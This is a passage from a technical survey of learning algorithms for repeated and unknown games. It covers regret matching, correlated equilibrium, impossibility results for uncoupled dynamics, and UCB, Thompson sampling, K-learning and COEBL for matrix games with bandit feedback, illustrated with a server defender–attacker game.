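$$D(y^*, y_{t+1}) - D(y^*, y_t) \ge \eta \left(x_t^\top A y^* - x_t^\top A y_t\right).$$

When these are added, $x_t^\top A y_t$ cancels. The two remaining terms, $x_t^\top A y^*$ and $x^{*\top} A y_t$, are both 2/9, because each equilibrium strategy earns exactly the value of the game against any strategy the other player uses. The players' combined distance from equilibrium therefore grows in every round unless they start there. Their average strategies converge, but the strategies they play each round circle the equilibrium on a widening path, as the defender favours server 1, the attacker moves to server 2, the defender follows, and the attacker goes back.

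Exp3 also wastes information when the learner can see the opponent's actions. Suppose the defender learns from the logs each morning which server the attacker tried. After a few hundred rounds, it would have a fair idea of the two catch rates. If the attacker tried server 2 yesterday, the defender could then estimate each row's average payoff against that attack, 0 for row 1 and about 1/3 for row 2, whichever server it had guarded. Exp3 ignores the log and records a zero for the row the defender didn't play.

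Shimkin and Shwartz (1996), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Strategies in Repeated Games Part II*, studied a learner with perfect observations that does not know which of the possible states of nature determines its rewards and wants a high worst-case total reward in every state. But Exp3 and its relatives, which do not use the opponent's actions, became the standard tools for unknown games. In a game with 100 rows, Exp3's regret bound is about 19 times as large as that of a multiplicative-weights player who sees every row's payoff. A learner who knew the matrix and saw the opponent's actions could compute those payoffs itself.

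## 2000 to 2012: games beyond two opposed players

In a zero-sum game, the two players' rewards cancel, so if both have low external regret, their average strategies are close to an equilibrium. In games where the rewards don't cancel, the players' average strategies can be far from equilibrium even if none of them has any regret.

For example, suppose two drivers meet at a crossing every day, and each can go or stop. The first number in each cell is the reward of the driver who picks the row.

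| | Go | Stop |
|---|---|---|
| **Go** | −9, −9 | 1, 0 |
| **Stop** | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

If the two drivers take turns going, each earns 1/2 per round on average. Always going would have earned −4 and always stopping 0, so both have negative external regret. Each driver goes half the time. But if they decided by independent fair coin tosses instead, they would crash in a quarter of the rounds and earn −2 each on average, and either could gain 2 by always stopping.

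There is also no longer a single value to aim for. The game has two pure Nash equilibria, in which one driver goes and the other stops, and a mixed one in which each goes with probability 1/10. The row driver earns 1 in one of these equilibria and 0 in the other two. If each driver plays their part in their own preferred equilibrium, they crash. A driver who runs Exp3 still secures, up to its regret, the most it could guarantee against a hostile opponent, but here that is 0, which it could get by always stopping.

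With three players, the argument fails even if the rewards sum to zero. Any two-player game becomes zero-sum if we add a third player who makes no choices and whose reward is minus the sum of the other two players' rewards. The two original players still face the same problem as before.

### Correlated equilibrium

Robert Aumann proposed a different target in 1974. Suppose a traffic light shows green to one driver and red to the other, and each is equally likely to get green. A driver who sees green should go, because the other sees red and will stop. A driver who sees red should stop, because going would cause a crash. Neither driver gains by disobeying the light, and each earns 1/2 on average, compared with 0 in the mixed Nash equilibrium.

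A correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution $\psi$ over the players' joint actions with this property. A referee draws a joint action $s$ from $\psi$ and privately tells each player its own part. For every player $i$ and every pair of actions $j$ and $k$,

$$\sum_{s:\, s_i = j} \psi(s)\,\big[u_i(k, s_{-i}) - u_i(s)\big] \le 0,$$

where $u_i$ is the player's reward and $s_{-i}$ is what the others do. In words, a player told to play $j$ cannot do better on average by playing $k$.

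Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium in which the players' instructions are independent. But some correlated equilibria are not Nash equilibria, or even mixtures of them. Suppose a traffic light shows red to both drivers a tenth of the time, as real lights do while changing. Obeying it is still a correlated equilibrium, in which the drivers sometimes both stop but never crash. No mixture of Nash equilibria has this result, because the only Nash equilibrium in which both drivers ever stop is the mixed one, in which they also sometimes crash.

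The conditions on $\psi$ are linear inequalities, so the correlated equilibria form a convex set with flat sides. The set of Nash equilibria can have a much more complicated shape.

### Regret matching

Hart and Mas-Colell (2000), in *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, found that players can reach this set without a traffic light or a referee. Each player needs to know its own payoffs and see what everyone did. Suppose that a player used action $j$ in round $t$. To choose its next action, it does the following:

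1. For every other action $k$, it goes through all the past rounds in which it played $j$ and adds up how much more it would have earned by playing $k$ in those rounds.
2. It divides the total by $t$ and replaces a negative result with zero. This is its regret $R_t(j,k)$.
3. It switches to $k$ with probability $R_t(j,k)/\mu$, and otherwise plays $j$ again.

The constant $\mu$ has to be large enough that the player always has some chance of repeating the previous action. If no reward is larger than $M$ in absolute value and the player has $n$ actions, any $\mu$ above $2M(n-1)$ is large enough.

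At the crossing, $M = 9$, so the drivers can use $\mu = 20$. Suppose both go on the first day and crash. Each would have earned 9 more by stopping, so each switches to stopping with probability 9/20. Suppose only the column driver switches. The row driver then earns 1 on the second day, its regret for not stopping falls to $(9-1)/2 = 4$, and the probability that it switches falls to 1/5. If the row driver goes and the column driver stops on nine days in a row, the row driver's regret reaches zero and it never stops again. The column driver has no regret for stopping, since it would have crashed on each of those days if it had gone, so the drivers have settled on a pure Nash equilibrium.

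Hart and Mas-Colell proved that when all players use regret matching, the empirical distribution of play, which records how often each joint action has occurred so far, converges with probability 1 to the set of correlated equilibria. The players' behavior need not settle, and the distribution may keep moving near the set without approaching any single point in it.

Correlated equilibrium is the right target because of how regret is defined. If $\psi(s)$ is the fraction of past rounds in which $s$ occurred, the left side of the inequality above is the player's average gain from replacing $j$ with $k$. So the empirical distribution approaches the set of correlated equilibria if and only if all the players' regrets go to zero.

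Hart and Mas-Colell first drove the regrets to zero with a more elaborate rule, which uses Blackwell's approachability theorem. The payoff vector has a coordinate for every ordered pair of actions $(j,k)$, and the player wants to make all of them non-positive. It chooses a mixed strategy $q$ that satisfies

$$\sum_k q(k) R_t(k,j) = q(j) \sum_k R_t(j,k) \quad \text{for every } j.$$

If the player drew an action from $q$ and then switched with probabilities proportional to its regrets, it would be as likely to switch into each action as out of it. The gains and losses from switching therefore cancel on average whatever the other players do, as Blackwell's theorem requires. The expected regrets shrink like $1/\sqrt{t}$ against any opponents.

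Regret matching avoids solving these equations because the player's switching does the averaging over many rounds. Its guarantee is weaker, because an opponent who knows the rule can keep the player's regrets positive. The rule also needs some chance of staying with the current choice. Suppose two people are rewarded only if they choose the same one of two meeting places, and they start at different ones. If both always switched when they had regrets, they would swap places for ever.

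### The same result from rewards alone

Hart and Mas-Colell adapted their rule to reward-only feedback in 2001, in *A Reinforcement Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, by estimating the regret with importance weighting, as Exp3 estimates rewards:

$$\frac{1}{t}\Bigg[\sum_{\tau:\, s_\tau = k} \frac{p_\tau(j)}{p_\tau(k)}\, r_\tau \;-\; \sum_{\tau:\, s_\tau = j} r_\tau\Bigg].$$

Here $s_\tau$ is the player's action in round $\tau$, $r_\tau$ is the player's reward, and $p_\tau(j)$ is the probability that the player would choose $j$. The second sum is what the player earned from playing $j$, and the first estimates what it would have earned by playing $k$ in those rounds instead. For example, a driver who goes with probability 0.1 and stops with probability 0.9 stops nine times, on average, for every time they go. If the driver goes and earns 1, the first sum therefore counts that reward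 as 9.

As in Exp3, the player also tries actions at random, here with a small probability that shrinks over time. Every limit point of the empirical distribution of play is then a correlated equilibrium, even though the players don't know their own payoff functions or how many others are playing.

Players can reach correlated equilibrium with almost no information, but this result applies only to the record of past play. It doesn't imply that their current strategies are close to a Nash equilibrium.

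### Why uncoupled dynamics can fail to find Nash equilibrium

Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, showed that no rule in a broad class of uncoupled learning rules can guarantee convergence to Nash equilibrium in all games. This holds even when each player knows its own payoff function, though not the others', and sees the others' exact mixed strategies, which is more information than any of the feedback models for unknown games provides.

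The theorem covers deterministic, continuous-time rules whose adjustments are smooth and depend only on the players' current strategies. Player $i$'s strategy moves as $\dot x_i = F_i(x; u_i)$, where $x$ lists everyone's strategies and $u_i$ is player $i$'s payoff function. Hart and Mas-Colell required the rule to converge to the Nash equilibrium from every starting point, in every game of a family in which each game has only one equilibrium. They also required the equilibrium to be stable, with the rule correcting small deviations at an exponential rate.

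Their shorter proof uses a game invented by James Jordan. Three players each show heads or tails. Player 1 wants to differ from player 2, player 2 from player 3, and player 3 from player 1. If player $i$ succeeds, it earns 1 for showing tails and $a_i$ for showing heads. When every $a_i$ is 1, the only equilibrium is for all three to show heads with probability 1/2.

Player 1's equilibrium probability must make player 3 indifferent between heads and tails, so it depends on $a_3$, not on player 1's own payoffs. If $a_3$ changes slightly, player 1's equilibrium probability becomes some $y$ near 1/2, while the other two stay at 1/2. The rule must come to rest at this new equilibrium, so player 1 does not adjust when the strategies are $(y, 1/2, 1/2)$. Player 1's payoffs are the same in both games and its rule is uncoupled, so it doesn't adjust at $(y, 1/2, 1/2)$ in the original game either.

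Player 1 therefore never corrects its own small deviation from 1/2 while the others are at 1/2, and the same is true of players 2 and 3. This means that the matrix of partial derivatives describing the motion near equilibrium has only zeros on its diagonal. Its eigenvalues add up to the sum of the diagonal entries, which is zero, so they cannot all have negative real parts. Stability requires that they do, so the rule cannot converge in the required way.

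Earlier impossibility results, starting with one by Lloyd Shapley in 1964, assumed that players move towards strategies that earn them more. Hart and Mas-Colell's impossibility theorem makes no such assumption, so the obstacle is that players don't know each other's payoffs. The theorem doesn't apply to two-player zero-sum games because a player who knows its own payoffs also knows its opponent's. In general, players can reach a correlated equilibrium, but they cannot always reach a Nash equilibrium, which requires them to choose their actions independently. Hart and Mas-Colell half-jokingly called this a "Coordination Conservation Law".

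### Searching at random

The theorem does not exclude rules that use randomness and memory. For example, the players could try strategies at random until they reach an equilibrium. But each player can only check whether its own strategy is a best response, so no player can recognise an equilibrium alone.

Hart and Mas-Colell (2006), in *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium*, found a simple way around this for games with a pure equilibrium, assuming that players see one another's actions. If no player's action changed between the last two rounds and a player's own action was a best response to the others' actions, the player repeats it. Otherwise, the player picks an action at random. At the crossing, if both drivers go twice in a row, each would have done better to stop, so both pick at random again. If one goes and the other stops twice in a row, neither has a reason to change,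 and they repeat those actions forever. In every game with a pure equilibrium, play reaches one with probability 1 and stays there. Players who remember only one round cannot guarantee this result.

Mixed equilibria are harder to reach. Hart and Mas-Colell proved that players who remember only a fixed number of past rounds can make the empirical distribution of play converge to an ε-equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than ε by deviating alone. But such players cannot ensure that their current mixed strategies converge. To do that, they also need a finite memory that can hold information for longer, such as the frequencies they have agreed on by chance.

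Foster and Young (2006), in *Regret testing*, gave a rule for players with reward-only feedback, who need not even know that they have an opponent. They describe a mixed strategy as a hat containing tickets with the names of actions. The player uses one hat for a "day" of $s$ rounds, drawing a ticket each round and then putting it back. Occasionally the telephone rings, and while on the phone the player picks an action uniformly at random. At the end of the day, the player compares the average reward from the hat with that from each action tried on the phone. If some action did better than the hat by more than a tolerance $\tau$, the player takes a new hat at random. Otherwise it keeps the old one.

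Players far from equilibrium soon notice and search again, while players near it rarely do. For $m$ actions and a probability $\lambda$ of a phone call in each round, Foster and Young show that players close enough to equilibrium change hats at the end of a day with probability at most $12m\,e^{-\lambda\tau^2 s/(256m)}$. Lengthening the day makes this probability as small as desired without reducing the chance that searching players find an equilibrium by chance within a couple of days, so in the long run the players spend nearly all their time near one.

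For every finite two-player game and every $\varepsilon > 0$, the parameters can be set so that at all sufficiently late times the players' current strategies form an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$. This is weaker than convergence, because unlucky payoffs will always occasionally make a player abandon a good strategy. If the players gradually tighten the parameters, their strategies converge in probability to the set of Nash equilibria, meaning that the probability that they are far from equilibrium in a given round goes to zero.

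For two players with two actions each, rewards between 0 and 1 and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, Foster and Young's sufficient conditions require each day to last at least $6 \times 10^{17}$ rounds. A sharper analysis might reduce that number, but the theorem is about what is possible in principle.

Germano and Lugosi (2007), in *Global Nash convergence of Foster and Young's regret testing*, modified regret testing so that the players' current strategies converge to a single Nash equilibrium with probability 1. Players tighten the parameters in stages and, after each stage, search only near their current strategies unless they have a large regret. Germano and Lugosi choose the stages so that the probabilities of failure have a finite sum, which implies that, with probability 1, only finitely many stages fail. The result holds for almost all games with any number of players, and with reward-only feedback.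 For the exceptional games, each player adds a little random noise to its own payoffs at the start, which yields convergence to an ε-equilibrium.

The players must still agree on when each block of rounds begins and on the sequence of parameters. They also need unbounded memory because the blocks keep getting longer.

### Trial and error

Peyton Young gave a simpler rule for games with a pure equilibrium in *Learning by Trial and Error* (2009). Each player remembers an action, the reward it expects from that action, and a mood:

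- A content player repeats its action but occasionally tries another one, which it adopts only if it earns more.
- If a content player's reward changes when it hasn't tried anything new, it becomes hopeful (after a rise) or watchful (after a fall) and waits a round. If the reward is still higher, it raises its expectations. If it is still lower, it becomes discontent.
- A discontent player chooses actions at random until, with a probability that depends on its latest reward, it accepts one and becomes content again.

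The moods let a player distinguish its own failed experiments from changes caused by another player. After a failed experiment, the player returns to its old action. If its reward drops for a reason it can't explain and stays low, it starts a wider search.

Young proved that in almost all games with a pure equilibrium, players who follow his learning rule and experiment rarely enough play a pure equilibrium as large a fraction of the time as desired. Because they never stop experimenting, they keep leaving the equilibrium. The rule compares single rewards, so it assumes that rewards contain no noise. The result also does not apply to the server game, which has no pure equilibrium.

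### What rewards alone cannot do, and how long it takes

In *Completely uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibria*, Babichenko (2012) showed that players using a rule like Young's can at best be at a pure equilibrium "most of the time". If players have a finite memory and see only their own actions and rewards, no rule makes the fraction of rounds spent at a pure equilibrium converge to 1 in almost all games that have one. Hart and Mas-Colell had expected such a limit in 2006, because a player who can't see the others has to keep checking whether another action has become better. Babichenko also showed that a finite-memory rule exists with which players, from some round on, always play an ε-equilibrium, which, unlike a pure equilibrium, leaves room for a little experimentation.

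Random search is slow, and Germano and Lugosi note that their method takes a time at least exponential in the number of players and actions. Sergiu Hart and Yishay Mansour showed in *How Long to Equilibrium?* (2010) that much of this delay is unavoidable when there are many players. They counted the bits of information that players must exchange if each initially knows only its own payoffs. In a game with $N$ players who have two actions each, a player's payoff table has $2^N$ entries. A pure equilibrium is a joint action at which no player can gain by changing only its own action, but each player initially knows only which joint actions meet this condition for itself. In the worst case, finding a pure equilibrium requires a number of bits exponential in $N$. Each player reveals at most one bit per round through its action, so the number of rounds is also exponential.

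Hart and Mansour proved an exponential lower bound on communication for mixed Nash equilibria as well. Reaching a correlated equilibrium requires only a number of bits polynomial in $N$, so the two kinds of equilibrium differ in how quickly players can reach them as well as in whether they can. The bound grows with the number of players, and it doesn't make two-player games hard in the same way, because two players could tell each other their whole payoff tables.

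Some games with many players have enough structure to avoid these difficulties. In strongly monotone games, which include some models of firms choosing how much to produce, players choose from a continuous range and there is one equilibrium. *Doubly Optimal No-Regret Online Learning in Strongly Monotone Games with Bandit Feedback* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives an algorithm for players who see only their own rewards. When they all use it, their current play converges to the equilibrium at a rate of about $1/\sqrt{T}$. Games such as the server game aren't strongly monotone in mixed strategies, because each player's reward is linear in its own probabilities.

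### People playing without knowing the game

Heinrich Nax, Maxwell Burton-Chellew, Stuart West and Peyton Young tested how people learn when their only feedback is the reward they receive in *Learning in a Black Box* (2013). The 236 participants played in groups of four for 20 rounds at a time. In each round, a participant received 40 coins and chose how many to contribute to a common pot. The experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.6 in some games and by 6.4 in others, then divided it equally.

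With a factor of 1.6, each coin a player contributes returns only 0.4 coins to that player. The only equilibrium is therefore to contribute nothing and keep 40 coins, although each player would get 64 if all contributed everything. With a factor of 6.4, each coin returns 1.6 coins to its contributor, so the only equilibrium is to contribute everything.

In the black-box condition, participants knew only that they could put coins into a box and that it would return some number of coins. They didn't know that they were in a game with others. In other conditions they knew the rules. People whose reward had fallen were more likely to change their contribution, and changed it by more, than people whose reward had risen. Participants also tended to keep changing their contribution in the same direction if that had raised their reward. Contributions moved towards the equilibrium at about the same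 rate whether or not participants knew the rules.

People searched more after a drop in reward, which resembles Young's rule and, more loosely, regret testing. But the experiment is an easy test of whether such behaviour finds an equilibrium, because a participant's best contribution was the same whatever the others did. Participants in the black box faced something close to a bandit problem with noisy rewards, and never had to find a mixed strategy or respond to a change in another participant's strategy.

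## 2019 to 2026: estimating the payoff matrix and playing optimistically

A defender who sees which server the attacker tried can estimate the payoff matrix by averaging past rewards for each pair of actions, then solve the estimated game by linear programming. The past observations stay valid even if the attacker later changes its behavior.

Maiti and colleagues credit O'Donoghue and colleagues with the first study of this approach in matrix games. Partial monitoring, an older general theory, covers learners who receive side information such as the opponent's action. But these games become exponentially large problems when expressed in that theory, which makes its algorithms impractical for them.

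A learner that relies only on average observed payoffs can abandon a good row too early. Suppose the opponent has a single column, so the learner faces a bandit problem with two rows. If the better row happens to give a low payoff the first time, the learner can stop playing it and never correct its estimate. The learner therefore also needs an incentive to return to entries it has rarely seen.

### Upper confidence bounds

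O'Donoghue and colleagues took that reason from bandit problems, where a standard method is to assume that each uncertain quantity is as high as the data plausibly allow. Their algorithm, UCB (for "upper confidence bound"), does this for every entry of the matrix. In each round the learner does the following:

1. For each pair $(i,j)$, it counts the rounds $n_{ij}$ in which the players chose row $i$ and column $j$, and computes the average reward $\bar A_{ij}$ over those rounds. If there are none, it sets the average to 0.
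2. It adds a bonus that shrinks as the count grows:
$$\tilde A_{ij} = \bar A_{ij} + b_{ij}, \qquad b_{ij} = \sqrt{\frac{2\log(2nmT^2)}{\max(1, n_{ij})}}.$$
3. It solves the game $\tilde A$ by linear programming and draws its row from the strategy that guarantees the most in that game.

The analysis assumes payoffs between 0 and 1 and noise with tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance 1. The bonus is then large enough that $\tilde A_{ij}$ is almost certainly above the true $A_{ij}$. For an entry the players have not yet sampled, the bonus alone exceeds 1, the largest possible payoff.

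In the server game with $T = 10{,}000$, the number under the square root is $41/n_{ij}$. Suppose that after 1,000 rounds the players have met 100 times at server 1 and 500 times at server 2, and have missed each other 200 times each way. Suppose also that all four averages happen to be exactly right. The inflated matrix is then

$$\tilde A \approx \begin{pmatrix} 1.31 & 0.45 \\ 0.45 & 0.62 \end{pmatrix},$$

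and the defender guards server 1 with probability 0.16, about half the equilibrium probability of 1/3. It overrates its catch rate at server 1, so it thinks that a light guard will deter the attacker. An attacker who noticed could go to server 1 every day and hold the defender to 0.11 per round, half the value of the game. But each of those attacks adds an observation to column 1. The bonuses there shrink, and the defender starts guarding server 1 more often.

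### Why the losses pay for themselves

The regret bound rests on the same mechanism. Suppose for now that every average is within its bonus of the truth, so that $A_{ij} \le \tilde A_{ij} \le A_{ij} + 2b_{ij}$. Let $v(\tilde A)$ be the value of the inflated game and $x_t$ the learner's strategy. Then

$$v \;\le\; v(\tilde A) \;\le\; x_t^\top \tilde A\, y_t .$$

The first inequality holds because raising the entries of a matrix cannot lower its value. The second holds because $x_t$ earns at least $v(\tilde A)$ in the inflated game against any strategy, including whatever $y_t$ the opponent uses. Subtracting the learner's true expected reward gives

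$$v - x_t^\top A y_t \;\le\; x_t^\top (\tilde A - A)\, y_t \;\le\; 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[b_{i_t j_t}\big],$$

where $(i_t, j_t)$ is the entry that the players hit in round $t$. The learner can therefore lose a lot only while the players are hitting entries it knows little about, and every hit makes that entry better known. The opponent can hide a column by never playing it, but a hidden column adds nothing to the right-hand side.

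The rest is a sum. Write $L = \log(2nmT^2)$. If the players hit an entry $N_{ij}$ times, its bonuses decline like $1/\sqrt{k}$ and add up to at most $2\sqrt{2L N_{ij}}$. The counts sum to $T$, so $\sum_{ij} \sqrt{N_{ij}}$ is largest when they are all equal, and then it is $\sqrt{nmT}$. The chance that some average ever strays further from the truth than its bonus is at most $1/T$, and in that case the learner loses at most $T$, which costs 1 in expectation. Altogether,

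$$\text{Nash regret} \;\le\; 1 + 4\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{nmT \log(2nmT^2)} .$$

O'Donoghue and colleagues state the theorem with 2 in place of $4\sqrt 2$. Their printed proof counts the bonus but omits the error of the average, which can be as large as the bonus, and it drops a factor of $\sqrt 2$ when summing. Correcting both mistakes doesn't change the growth rate. For a two-by-two game over 10,000 rounds, their bound is about 1,800, or 0.18 per round, and the corrected one is about 5,100, or 0.51 per round. The value of the server game is 0.22, so the corrected bound guarantees the defender nothing until about 63,000 rounds.

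Exp3's regret bound over 10,000 rounds is only about 310 and does not depend on $m$, whereas the UCB bound grows with $\sqrt m$. A learner who relied on the proofs alone would therefore ignore the logs and run Exp3. Nor can the UCB bound be improved to grow more slowly than $\sqrt T$, because Maiti and colleagues constructed an opponent that forces UCB to incur regret of that order in the server game.

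### Thompson sampling and the opponent with a secret

Thompson sampling is a popular alternative in bandit problems. The learner keeps a probability distribution over the possible payoffs and updates it after every observation. In each round, it draws one possibility at random from this distribution and acts as if it were true. In a matrix game, it draws a whole matrix and plays an equilibrium strategy for it. Thompson sampling does not need a hand-designed bonus, and in single-player problems its guarantees are comparable to UCB's.

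O'Donoghue and colleagues showed that it can fail completely against an opponent, using the game with an unknown entry described earlier,

$$\begin{pmatrix} r & 0 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The learner believes that $r$ is equally likely to be 1 or −1 and knows the other entries. In fact $r = 1$, so the value of the game is 0, but the opponent always plays column 2, so the learner never observes $r$ and its beliefs never change. In each round it draws $r = 1$ or $r = -1$ with equal probability. If it draws 1, it plays row 1 and loses nothing. If it draws −1, it mixes the rows equally. It therefore plays row 2 in a quarter of the rounds and loses 1 each time, so its regret is $T/4$, or 2,500 after 10,000 rounds.

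UCB handles the same game easily. Its estimate of $r$ starts high and stays high because nothing contradicts it. It also overestimates the −1 entry at first, but it can test that entry, and each time it does, it loses 1 and the bonus shrinks. Without reward noise, it plays row 2 fewer than 40 times in 10,000 rounds and row 1 the rest of the time.

The proof for UCB fails for Thompson sampling at its first step, which requires the value of the assumed game to be at least the true value. When the learner draws $r = -1$, the assumed game has value −1/2, while the true game has value 0. In a single-player problem such pessimistic draws do limited harm, because Thompson sampling suffers large regret in a round only if it is also learning about the best action. Here the opponent can cause large regret while keeping the learner from learning about the best action. The counterexample requires an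 opponent who knows $r$ and keeps it hidden, so it leaves open how Thompson sampling performs in self-play, where both players have the same information.

### K-learning

O'Donoghue and colleagues also adapted K-learning, which O'Donoghue had introduced in 2018 for single-player problems. It works from beliefs about the matrix, as Thompson sampling does, but it averages over them instead of betting on one draw. Let $a_i$ be row $i$ of the matrix, $y$ a strategy of the opponent and $\tau$ a positive number that works like a temperature. The learner gives row $i$ the score

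$$s_i(y,\tau) = \tau \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{a_i^\top y/\tau}\big],$$

where the expectation is over its current beliefs. If the learner knows the row exactly, the score is the row's expected reward $a_i^\top y$. If it believes that the entries are independent and normally distributed with variances $\sigma_{ij}^2$, the score is the mean reward plus $\sum_j \sigma_{ij}^2 y_j^2/(2\tau)$. Uncertainty therefore raises a row's score, much as the bonus does in UCB.

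The learner then finds the $y$ and $\tau$ that minimise $\tau \log \sum_i e^{s_i/\tau}$, a smoothed version of the highest score, and plays row $i$ with probability proportional to $e^{s_i/\tau}$. The minimisation is convex, and fast solvers exist for it.

In the game with the unknown $r$, the score of row 1 is $\tau \log \cosh(y_1/\tau)$, which is never negative, and the score of row 2 is $-y_2$. The smoothed maximum is smallest when $y = (0,1)$ and $\tau$ approaches 0. Row 1 then scores 0 and row 2 scores −1, so the learner always plays row 1 and loses nothing, although it never learns $r$.

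The expected Nash regret of K-learning is at most $2\sqrt{nmT \log n\,(1+\log T)}$, about 1,060 for a two-by-two game over 10,000 rounds. This guarantee is weaker than the one for UCB because it averages over games drawn from the learner's initial beliefs, so regret can be large in a game that was unlikely under those beliefs.

### Simulations

O'Donoghue and colleagues first compared the algorithms on rock-paper-scissors, adding normal noise with variance 1 to the payoffs and averaging 100 runs of 1,000 rounds each. When each algorithm played against a copy of itself, UCB and K-learning moved quickly towards the equilibrium, and Thompson sampling also did well. Exp3 circled the equilibrium, with the two copies winning and losing in turn, and got no closer to it.

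They then replaced the copy with an opponent that knew the matrix and the learner's mixed strategy and always chose the best reply. Thompson sampling lost heavily, even though the learner can observe every entry of this game. Exp3 slowly approached the equilibrium, the only strategy that such an opponent cannot exploit. In direct matches, UCB and K-learning both beat Exp3, and UCB had a slight advantage over K-learning.

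The second test was a "robust bandit" problem, in which the reward depends on the learner's action and on an outcome that nature selects. In a clinical trial, for example, doctors may discover a relevant trait of the patient only after choosing the treatment. The learner had 10 actions, nature had 5 outcomes, and the experimenters drew the payoffs from a normal distribution with mean 0.5. Nature's policy stayed fixed for 50 rounds at a time and then changed at random. In a second version, a best-responding opponent replaced nature. Two "naive" algorithms ignored the outcomes and treated the problem as an ordinary bandit. The runs again lasted 1,000 rounds, and the table shows how often each algorithm received a negative reward and its average reward.

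| Algorithm | Negative rewards (nature) | Average reward (nature) | Negative rewards (best response) | Average reward (best response) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-learning | 0.7% | 0.94 | 5.1% | 0.42 |
| UCB | 3.4% | 1.00 | 18.8% | 0.30 |
| Thompson sampling | 2.3% | 0.79 | 37.4% | 0.03 |
| Exp3 | 9.0% | 1.09 | 19.5% | 0.18 |
| Naive Thompson sampling | 15.9% | 1.16 | 100% | −1.70 |
| Naive UCB | 14.1% | 1.27 | 100% | −1.71 |

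The naive algorithms earned the most when outcomes came from nature, which was not adversarial, but they lost in every round against an adversarial opponent. K-learning earned about a quarter less than naive UCB against nature, but it almost never had a bad round. Whether K-learning is the better choice depends on whether nature or an adversary determines the outcomes.

Exp3 falls in between because it adapts to exploit the opponent's past play. O'Donoghue and colleagues illustrate this with a rock-paper-scissors opponent who plays scissors 60% of the time and the other two actions 20% each. Exp3 drifts towards always playing rock, which wins 0.4 per round on average. UCB and K-learning learn the equilibrium strategy, which averages zero against this opponent. If the opponent switches to paper, Exp3 loses nearly 1 per round until it adapts, while the other two still average zero.

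UCB earned more than Exp3 against the best-responding opponent, even though its theoretical guarantee is much weaker. For a 10-by-5 game over 1,000 rounds with payoffs between 0 and 1, Exp3's regret bound is about 400. The repaired bound for UCB is more than 5,000, which is uninformative because regret cannot exceed 1,000. Neither the bounds nor the simulations settle which algorithm is better in general, because the bounds cover the worst game and the worst opponent, while the simulations cover a short stretch of two fairly small games.

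### Randomness that stays optimistic

Thompson sampling fails in the game above because half of its draws are too low. A learner could still randomise if nearly all its draws were too high. Lin (2025), in *Randomised Optimism via Competitive Co-Evolution for Matrix Games with Bandit Feedback*, analysed an algorithm of this kind, COEBL, for games in which both players have $d$ actions. In each round, the learner replaces every average $\bar A_{ij}$ with a draw from a normal distribution with

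$$\text{mean } \bar A_{ij} + \sqrt{\frac{c\log(2T^2d^2)}{n_{ij}+1}} \quad\text{and standard deviation } \frac{1}{n_{ij}},$$

using 1 in place of $n_{ij}$ if nobody has hit the entry. The constant $c$ sets the size of the bonus.

Lin describes COEBL in evolutionary terms. The random draw is a mutation, and a strategy's fitness is the payoff it guarantees in the mutated matrix. The learner computes the fittest strategy and adopts it only if it is strictly fitter than its current one. Because the new strategy is optimal for the mutated matrix, the learner keeps the old one only when the two tie. Apart from such ties, COEBL is UCB with noise in the bonus.

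Lin proved that for $c \ge 8$ and $T \ge 2d^2$ the Nash regret of COEBL is at most $2\sqrt{2cTd^2\log(2T^2d^2)}$ against any opponent. This bound grows at the same rate as the one for UCB. The proof omits the error of the averages, as the UCB proof does, so the constant is again too small. With $c = 8$, the chance that a draw falls below the true entry is at most $1/(2T^2d^2)$. In the game with the unknown $r$, a COEBL learner would almost never draw an $r$ low enough to make it return to row 2.

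Lin tested COEBL against UCB, Exp3 and a variant of Exp3 in 50 runs of up to 3,000 rounds. In rock-paper-scissors, COEBL clearly beat both versions of Exp3, but beat UCB by only 5 to 10 in total reward after round 2,000. The other two games each had a single pure equilibrium. In the string game, each player writes down a string of zeros and ones, and the player with more ones wins. In the number game, the player with the larger number wins. Strings of 2 to 7 digits gave each player between 4 and 128 actions. COEBL beat every rival at every size of the string game, by margins of 16 to 390. In self-play, only COEBL reached the equilibrium, with 4 and 8 actions in the string game and with 4, 8 and 16 in the number game. No algorithm reached it with more actions.

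It's hard to tell from these tests whether the randomness helped. In the two larger games Lin set $c = 8$, which makes the bonus about twice as large as UCB's. For an entry that the players have tried 100 times in a game with 8 actions, COEBL's bonus is about 1.3, and its random part has a standard deviation of only 0.01. The random part may matter early on, when it breaks ties among entries that nobody has tried. A version of UCB with a doubled bonus would have been a useful comparison. The failures with many actions are easier to explain, because a game with 64 actions per player has 4,096 entries and the players cannot try them all in 3,000 rounds.

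### When the matrix changes

Averages of past observations are useful only if the matrix stays the same. *Competing Against Equilibria in Zero-Sum Games with Evolving Payoffs* (Rivera Cardoso, Abernethy and colleagues, 2020), an extended version of a 2019 conference paper, studies games in which the matrix can change arbitrarily, giving a sequence $A_1, \dots, A_T$. Multiplicative weights and Exp3 still guarantee low external regret, but low external regret for both players may no longer bring their average reward close to the value of the game, as it does with a fixed matrix.

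The target in this setting is the value of the summed matrix $\sum_t A_t$. Rivera Cardoso and colleagues define Nash equilibrium regret as the absolute difference between this value and the learner's total reward. Unlike Nash regret, it is also large when the learner earns far more than the value. They proved that no algorithm can keep this regret and both players' external regrets all growing more slowly than $T$ for every sequence of matrices, even if the players see the whole matrix after each round.

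The proof compares two scenarios that begin with the same $T/2$ rounds of matching pennies. In the first scenario, all payoffs are zero from then on. In the second, the learner's row 1 wins 1 and its row 2 loses 1, whatever the opponent does. The summed matrices are

$$\frac T2\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac T2\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ -2 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

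and both have value 0. In the second, the opponent secures this by always playing column 2.

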